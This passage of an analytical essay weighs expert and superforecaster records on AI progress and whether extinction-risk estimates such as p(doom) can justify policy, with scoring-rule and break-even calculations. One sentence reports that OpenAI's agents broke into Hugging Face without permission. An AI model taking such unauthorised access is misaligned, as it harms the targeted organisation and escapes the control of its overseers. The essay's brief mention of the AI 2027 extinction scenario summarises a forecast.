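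By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth, achieved in July 2025, was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

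| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and a logarithmic score of −ln(0.086), or about 2.45. The superforecasters' 2.3% gets about 0.95 and 3.77. Lower scores are better on both rules, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored much better than either group. The logarithmic scores differ by ln(8.6/2.3), or about 1.32, because the experts gave the event almost four times as much probability.

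These results suggest that the experts may have been better informed about AI, but the four questions were not independent tests. Large language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so a forecaster who underestimated them on one question was likely to do so on the others. Across all the resolved questions, experts answering within their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

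Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may be because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they follow, whether or not it happens.

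The tournament may also have had too few experts in machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in the field. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, the organisers had apparently chosen experts who had a respectable publication on one of the catastrophic risks. He dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he may have missed some. Still, the results are weak evidence of how well people like Hinton or Coxon would have done.

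McCluskey also suggested that the superforecasters' figures were low because many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Their suspicion was reasonable given the history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A forecaster who discounted such claims would have been right for decades, but badly wrong about the three years after 2022.

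### Simple rules, crowds and extinction

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two rules that required no knowledge of the subject. One was to predict no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same about political experts twenty years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But a no-change rule would have failed completely on the AI benchmarks.

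Extending a trend works only if the forecaster picks the right one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction and generalized it into a law of accelerating progress. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Coal extraction was growing about as fast as he said, but it was weak evidence about the progress of thought.

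The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, because guesses that were too high partly cancelled guesses that were too low. The median forecasts may also have beaten the no-change rule, though they didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is a good reason to prefer the median of many experts to the opinion of one famous scientist. But a median can't remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone's forecasts of AI progress were too low.

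The most important result for AI policy is that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had little or no relationship to their views on long-term risks, including extinction. When the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate were neither more nor less worried than the others, and every correlation was close to zero. The tournament therefore does not justify dismissing the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk because superforecasters have better records, or the superforecasters' 0.38% because they misjudged the olympiad. However, only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the tournament could have missed a modest relationship between skill at forecasting AI and beliefs about its dangers.

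### Forecasts since 2025

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for predictions about AI, many of them precise enough to check within a year or two. This gives forecasters the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommended.

Some recent expert forecasts have proved much too low. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that in 2026 the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming tasks, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

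A reader commented that the test set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best models when the question was asked had each solved one, and had solved three different problems between them. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% could plausibly solve five. GPT-5.2's programming ability may therefore have improved less than its score, but the forecast was still wrong because the question asked about the score.

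METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. The longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey that asked for forecasts for the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

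Those forecasts could still turn out right. But if the horizon doubles even once between May and the end of December, it will pass six hours, and all three medians will be about half the true figure.

Superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier mistakes. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did. In the 2026 survey, their median date for AI reaching 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. In the nine months before that survey, they also raised their estimates of AI's overall effect on society by about twice as much as the experts did. No one will know whether the new forecasts are better calibrated until the dates arrive.

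LEAP has also shown how easily people can misread a forecast. In its first survey, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported that as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

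The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. In it, AI could complete roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected much less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covered slower progress too, and that other survey questions suited more sceptical views. That is a fair reading of the question, but such an ambitious lowest option may still make fast progress seem normal, as in the framing effects described earlier.

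RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted under researchers' direction, lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses. It also finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. It treats this agreement as a sign that the shift is real, but the agreement also suggests a fault in the earlier forecasts. If forecasters use all their evidence, their revisions should roughly cancel out over time, because they would already have made any revision they could foresee. Years of revisions towards earlier dates suggest that these forecasters have been adjusting too slowly. However, they all follow the same news about the same few companies, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

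### Radiologists and AI 2027

Experts have also overestimated how quickly AI would advance. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to help read some scans, but many can't find enough radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

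Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists combined a forecast about AI's capability with advice about policy. The forecast was too confident, but it was about his own subject, and AI systems did become good at many image-reading tasks. The advice depended on how hospitals work. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures, and somebody has to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Automating a task is different from automating an occupation, and respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave dates decades apart for the two. Training a radiologist takes years, so a country that had stopped training them in 2016, as Hinton advised, would have an even worse shortage now.

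*AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, is a more detailed forecast of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of its other predictions were on track.

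If that pace continued, an event set at the end of 2027, 32 months after the scenario's publication, would take about 49 months and arrive in the spring of 2029. This is only a rough guide, because in the scenario progress accelerates as AI speeds up AI research. Progress was about a third slower than the scenario predicted, which is a respectable result for a detailed forecast of a new technology. The experts on the LEAP panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro by a larger margin. However, the scenario's authors assessed their own forecast, and only the least dramatic part of it. Their predictions for 2030 could still be wrong even though those for 2025 were roughly right.

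In late November, the psychologist Steven Pinker observed in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that 2027 was only about six weeks away. He noted that the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario had called it the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. But the passage he quotes dates human extinction to mid-2030. If 2027 passed without the predicted advances, that would count against the scenario's account of AI progress, but the date it forecast for extinction would not yet have arrived.

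### Alexander's case against the sceptics

Pinker was answering Alexander, who argues that sceptics have a poor forecasting record of their own. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, explaining in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He added that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than which speaker persuades an audience.

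In a letter of reply, Alexander listed times when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much, starting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots failed to infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and wrote that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially".

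In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remembers the 2022 discussion in much the same way. He writes that Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3's abilities turned out to be better evidence than its blunders of how AI would develop over the next four years.

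Pinker defends himself partly by arguing that Alexander misunderstands intelligence. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, rather than having a place on a single scale that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He also says that such a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that models better at one kind of task are usually better at most others, and cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

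Alexander has the stronger argument about the direction of progress. A sceptic who expects AI to stall needs to explain why it will stall at a particular level, and the earlier explanations have failed. But a common factor in test scores doesn't rebut Pinker's point about experiments. Even a model that excelled at every written test might still need a laboratory result to determine whether a new virus would spread.

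Alexander also chose which of Pinker's remarks to quote, and those he describes had no probabilities attached, so neither scoring rule applies to them. Pinker has conceded the main point anyway, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and human control.

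He still rejects the step from capable AI to extinction. He thinks stories such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) contains an earlier version of his complaint, that people who fear extinction build long chains of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". His mistakes about GPT-3 are a good reason to distrust his predictions about what GPT-7 will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to distrust his view on whether a more capable model would want to harm anyone.

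### From capability to harm

Alexander's analysis of the 2022 tournament helps show how much errors about capability should change a risk estimate. He divides extinction by AI into three steps: AI reaches human level by 2100, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. If P is the probability of the first step and C is the probability of the other two given the first, the risk is P × C.

Progress on benchmarks is mainly evidence about whether human-level AI is coming. Alexander guessed from the published answers that participants put the probability of that at around 80%. Someone who began at 80% and is now certain should multiply their risk estimate by 1/0.8, or 1.25. This would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.48%, still far below the experts' 3%.

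When the institute asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is a larger change than the simple calculation gives, perhaps because an earlier date leaves more time before 2100 for things to go wrong. But 1% is still only a third of the experts' original figure. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute went back to a few of the participants, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. A superforecaster can therefore admit to having been badly wrong about the olympiad and still reasonably think extinction is very unlikely.

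The same reasoning applies to the worried experts. They were less wrong than superforecasters about the four AI results, which is a reason to listen to them about the next benchmark, but their estimate of C has never been tested.

Errors in forecasting capabilities matter more when an estimate of C depends on speed. The sceptics in the institute's later experiment expected people to have time to notice and fix problems. Progress has since been faster than most forecasters expected, so that argument for a low estimate is weaker than it was in 2023. The failure of Hinton's radiology forecast supports the sceptics' argument, however, because hospitals adopted AI much more slowly than its ability to read scans seemed to allow.

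Slow adoption of AI is more reassuring about some harms than others. An employer who wants to replace workers with AI has to buy the software, reorganise the work and perhaps satisfy a regulator, so large job losses may take years. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing anyone's permission. Slow adoption could make such attacks more dangerous if defenders take up new tools later than attackers.

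The record also weakens two arguments that politicians often hear: that a dangerous ability is decades away, so preparing for it can wait, and that disaster will come by a particular date unless the government acts. Careful forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years, so a government shouldn't rely on a forecast like that for its safety. Hinton may be right when he tells Congress that it has about a year to set up safeguards, but his radiology forecast is a reason not to treat the date as precise.

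Fisher and Severini argue that predictions about whether AI will transform society rest less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history and how technologies develop. They note that Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and has linked his own fear of extinction to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, checking his predictions about neural networks won't help much in judging how far to trust his p(doom).

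More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Some concern actual harm, including how many international health emergencies kill at least 10,000 people and whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon and causes significant casualties. Forecasters who do well on those will have shown some skill at predicting harm, though harm much smaller and more familiar than human extinction caused by AI.

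## Can estimates of extinction risk justify policy?

Governments have to decide now whether to regulate AI, but nobody has shown skill at predicting human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using extinction estimates to make that decision. They think every published estimate of extinction risk from AI is a guess, and that a guess cannot justify a law restricting what people may do.

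Their objection, which is narrower than the title suggests, is that too little evidence supports the extinction figures. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they do not object to academics forecasting extinction or companies using such forecasts privately. They also think forecasts of AI's test scores or economic effects can be useful to governments.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

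The argument begins with the principle that a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and shouldn't rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this public justification. A company can't ignore a law against releasing its model openly the way a bettor can ignore a tip on a horse race, so officials have to explain why the risk is high enough to justify the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could base that explanation only on past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

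Forecasters who use past cases need a reference class, the set of cases from which they take a base rate. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city. Another insurer might choose a different set of drivers and get a figure perhaps 20% higher or lower, which is close enough to sell insurance. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but that forecasters could still treat it as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement.

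People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on which past cases are counted. If an event has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If the trials are ten technologies that transformed society, none of which caused extinction, the chance is 1/12, or about 8%. If they are a thousand notable inventions, it is about 0.1%. Both lists are defensible, and neither could have included an extinction, because no one would have survived to compile the list.

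Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate extinction risk reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extends its trend in death tolls to the whole human population, and gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. But a bend in the trend line too slight to notice in the data could make the answer a thousand times lower. titotal presents the figure as a warning against such extrapolation.

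A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as their example. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often to expect a large one. Researchers can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture, and a sceptic can check each step of the reasoning.

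There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimates don't address whether people would lose control of such an AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes existential risk seriously, also says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

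The asteroid case is less clear-cut than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. titotal points out that astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid heading for Earth, but not the chance that people would manage to deflect it. The overall risk therefore depends partly on human behaviour, as it does with AI.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters went above 1%, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the organisers' graph. The top of the experts' middle half was therefore at least 100 times the bottom of the superforecasters' middle half. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, without quantitative models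 behind it.

When forecasters disagree this widely, most of them must be badly wrong, but some may be roughly right. If officials could tell which forecasters to believe, they could use their forecasts and explain the choice to the public by pointing to those forecasters' past success.

### Can a track record expose an overestimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success can't show that their estimates of extinction risk are reliable, because exaggerating rare risks barely changes their score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better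 average score.

Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε, which happens on one question in a hundred. On such a question, G's expected logarithmic penalty exceeds F's by

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Under the Brier score, the expected gap on a question where they disagree is (ε − p)², and the average over all questions is ε³/3, or about 0.00000033.

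These gaps are tiny compared with luck. If F and G answer separate sets of questions, one of them may happen to get easier questions or kinder outcomes. The variance of a single score, V, is 1/4 under the logarithmic rule and 7/180 under the Brier rule. If D is the expected gap and each forecaster answers N questions, F wins 95% of the time when D equals 1.645 standard deviations of the difference between the two averages. Solving for N gives

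N = 1.645² × 2V / D².

The answer is about 2 billion forecasts each under the logarithmic score and about 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor give 100 million and 1 trillion. They say in a footnote that they calculated only how N grows as the floor shrinks, in proportion to 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively. Leaving out the constants makes little difference to their Brier figure, but it makes their logarithmic figure about a twentieth of what it should be. Their case is therefore stronger, on their own assumptions, than they claimed.

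However, they assumed that the forecasters answer different questions, and in a tournament everyone answers the same ones. F and G then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, so most of the luck cancels. The variance of the difference between their scores on a single question is therefore not 2V but only about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 under the Brier rule. Using these variances gives very different answers.

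| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor | Separate questions | Shared questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

The figures for shared questions are slightly too low because they were calculated as if luck followed a bell curve, when it depends on the roughly five unlikely events that happen. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000, which is still less than one ten-thousandth of the figure for separate questions.

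An organiser could use fewer questions, about 1,400, by including only those with true probabilities below 1%, because only those help to separate F from G. The organiser would have to choose the questions before knowing the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred rewards people for exaggerating the chance of such events. For example, someone who predicts a crash every year looks brilliant if the public only remembers the years with crashes.

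Seismologists already compare forecasts of rare events on shared questions. They divide a region into small cells and use each model to estimate the chance of an earthquake in every cell. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared two models, one giving every cell a probability of 0.1% and the other a third of that. With 10,000 cells, the Brier score failed to separate them 79% of the time when the higher probability was correct and 85% of the time when the lower one was. Using more cells or waiting longer makes it easier to tell such models apart.

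Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, the result would already be suspicious, because it would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) if the forecasts were accurate. But the 2022 tournament asked fewer than 300 questions, so its results can't reveal the habit.

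Their conclusion about extinction still holds, but for a different reason, which is the lack of similar cases. No scoring rule can make up for that. A forecaster could prove over thousands of questions that they don't exaggerate the risk of earthquakes or plane crashes. That would show they are careful with small probabilities, but not that they understand superintelligent AI. The F and G calculation adds little to this argument.

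Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The penalty under the logarithmic rule has no upper limit, so someone unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 2% has a reason to lean towards 2%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) mentions the criticism that the rule punishes forecasters too heavily for giving 0% to something that happens, and responds that nobody should give 0% to a possible event.

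A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% does best to state the average, about 1%. That is also the right number for a government weighing expected losses. The difficulty is justifying the 2%. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, wishing to be humble, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

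### Three replies

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied that numbers are useful even for events without precedent. People who refuse to give probabilities still say that a risk is "negligible" or "a distinct possibility", and readers disagree widely about what such phrases mean. Numbers also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspapers and magazines published confident articles on both sides.

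The employee also described two people who disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would move to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%, so it would surprise the first person much more.

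The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the total risk that person started with. This slip supports the employee's case, because nobody could have found it if the two people had only said "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily someone can write down precise probabilities without thinking them through.

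The critics have a good answer to the Ukraine example. Russia had already invaded Ukraine in 2014, satellite images showed its troops at the border, and forecasters learned within weeks whether it would invade again. Forecasts of human extinction have no such precedent, direct evidence, or quick resolution. People can also interpret the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15%. They would use the term for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of that.

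Defenders of p(doom) reply that a government can't avoid estimating the risk, at least implicitly. If it rejects a safety measure as too expensive, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify the cost. Defenders would rather make that judgment public so that others can criticise it.

This is true, but turning down one measure reveals at most an upper limit on the risk, and a government may have other reasons for doing so, such as doubts about whether the measure is legal or would work. Officials also don't need a single figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that risk specialists accept subjective probabilities but also use ranges when knowledge is poor. "Somewhere between one in a million and 10%" is an honest summary of what the tournament's participants believe. A critic can fairly say that 3% hides this uncertainty, but a defender can reply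 that even the wide range rules out treating the risk as zero.

The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their argument about uncertainty also applies to their own claims. After arguing that nobody can estimate the risk, they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and is "likely to increase" existential risk. Several readers asked how they could know this. If the evidence can't support an estimate of 10%, it's hard to see how it supports a claim that a restriction would increase the risk.

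*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further and treats uncertainty as a reason to act. It argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compared the situation to a reliable message that aliens will arrive in twenty years, for which governments would prepare even without a reference class or a theory of alien behaviour.

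Narayanan and Kapoor reply, also in a footnote, that only people who want the state to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. The alien comparison also assumes that the message is reliable, whereas people dispute whether superintelligent AI will arrive. The 1% figure needs a source too.

Placing the burden of justification on the government is reasonable, since a government that could ban anything it couldn't prove safe would have almost unlimited power. But this principle is about who must justify a law, and ignorance about the risk isn't evidence that restrictions would raise it. The principle also fits some activities better than others. If a company builds something that might kill people who never agreed to it, they can reasonably object too, and leaving the company alone doesn't treat both sides equally. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of public justification supports caution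 about bans, but it doesn't settle whose objection should win.

### When the number changes the decision

Whether the dispute matters for a particular policy depends on what the policy costs and how well it works. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if the government does nothing, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction of the risk that the policy removes, and C the policy's cost. The policy prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when that is greater than C, which means when p is greater than

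C / (rL).

This is the break-even probability. Officials don't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below that figure. American regulators have used this method when they couldn't measure a benefit well. The law review article *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* reports that the White House budget office strongly recommended it.

Two hypothetical policies would each remove a fifth of the risk, but one costs 0.5% of L and the other costs 0.01%. The table compares them using the tournament's median probabilities of extinction by 2100.

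| | Costly policy | Cheap policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 0.5% of L | 0.01% of L |
| Break-even probability | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Net gain at the experts' 3% | +0.10% of L | +0.59% of L |
| Net gain at the superforecasters' 0.38% | −0.42% of L | +0.07% of L |

Both groups' medians justify the cheap policy, but only the experts' median justifies the costly one, so the case for the costly policy depends on which group the government believes. Members of each group also disagree with one another. At least a quarter of the experts gave a figure too low to justify the costly policy, and some superforecasters gave answers so close to zero that they might not justify even the cheap one.

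US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which can be used to put L in dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, which Stanford GSB (2026) puts at around $86,000. With L at $10 million per person, the costly policy in the table would cost each person $50,000 in total and the cheap one $1,000.

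Jones's method also answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They worry that people can use a tiny probability to justify anything if they put an enormous value on all future generations. Jones counts only people alive today and still gets a large number.

But his result depends heavily on r. He suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 per person is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output per head, if the money removes the whole 1% risk. If it removes only a fifth, the justified amount falls to about 1.2%. Values taken from small everyday risks also stop making sense for large ones. At a 10% risk, the same method implies that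 each person would pay $1 million, which most people don't have.

The choice of forecaster can decide whether a policy looks justified. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether speeding up science is worth the danger that somebody will use new biology to build a deadly virus. He calculated that the domain experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures should not speed up science if they value the future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures should speed it up unless they put an extremely high value on the distant future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures but can't prove that they are right.

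Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive and coercive policies, such as a halt to frontier training. These cost enough that the case for them may depend on whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%. The objection is weaker against cheap measures, because an official defending the cheap policy only has to persuade the public that the risk is more than one in 2,000. Someone who thinks it is one in a million can still reject the policy, but far fewer informed people hold that view. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, since they say forecasts need less justification when less is at stake.

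### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats L and C as known. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying a probability by a loss doesn't determine how much humanity's future is worth. People who count only the living will put a very different value on L than people who count trillions of possible descendants.

The cost C has to include the good things a policy would delay. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on whether particle-collider experiments could destroy the Earth, considers the objection that a limit on acceptable risk ignores the experiments' benefits. AI's benefits could be enormous. In his slides, Jones (2025) calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. It is 33% under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, and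 2% or less if extra income loses its value faster. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people should accept about 25%, because it makes little difference to a person whether they die of cancer or of AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious result. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, a government acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If it couldn't remove the risk completely, it might refuse to develop AI that can do all human work. It could accept the remaining risk only if people's wellbeing can keep rising without limit as they get richer. None of these economists disputes the arithmetic of expected losses. Their answers differ because they assume different things about how much people want more wealth and longer lives, which AI researchers have no special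 knowledge of.

Another problem is that p in the formula is the risk if the government does nothing, while the p(doom) an expert reports usually includes a guess about what governments will do. If an expert says 3% and thinks there is an even chance of a policy that would remove 90% of the risk, the risk without the policy must be 3% / 0.55, or about 5.5%. That is enough for a policy that narrowly passed at 3% to pass comfortably. Asteroids don't raise this problem, because astronomers can calculate what happens if nobody acts. With AI, "doing nothing" is hard even to define, since companies already work on controlling their models in order to sell them.

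The formula also assumes a single choice between acting and not acting. A government could start with a cheap measure, learn from it and then decide about the expensive one. A government can repeal many laws but cannot undo an extinction, which is a reason to act early. However, a law that creates powerful interests may be hard to repeal. The formula also omits smaller disasters that the same policy might prevent, such as a large cyberattack. Including them would lower the break-even probability.

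Harm caused by the policy itself raises it. A halt in one country might move development to a less careful one, and strict licensing might leave a few companies with dangerous power. If h is the probability of catastrophe that the policy adds, the break-even probability becomes

C / (rL) + h / r.

Suppose the cheap policy has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. With r at one fifth, h / r is 0.5%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.05% to 0.55%. The superforecasters' 0.38% no longer justifies the policy, though the experts' 3% still does. A side effect too small to measure can therefore change whether a cheap policy is justified. Researchers have spent years asking experts for p in surveys and tournaments, but r and h matter just as much, and estimating them takes knowledge of how companies and foreign governments would respond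 to the law.

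## Does technical knowledge of AI qualify someone to write its rules?

Few AI researchers have studied how companies or foreign governments respond to laws. Some critics conclude that politicians should stop treating AI researchers as authorities on AI policy, however well they understand the systems they build.

### The case against deferring to insiders

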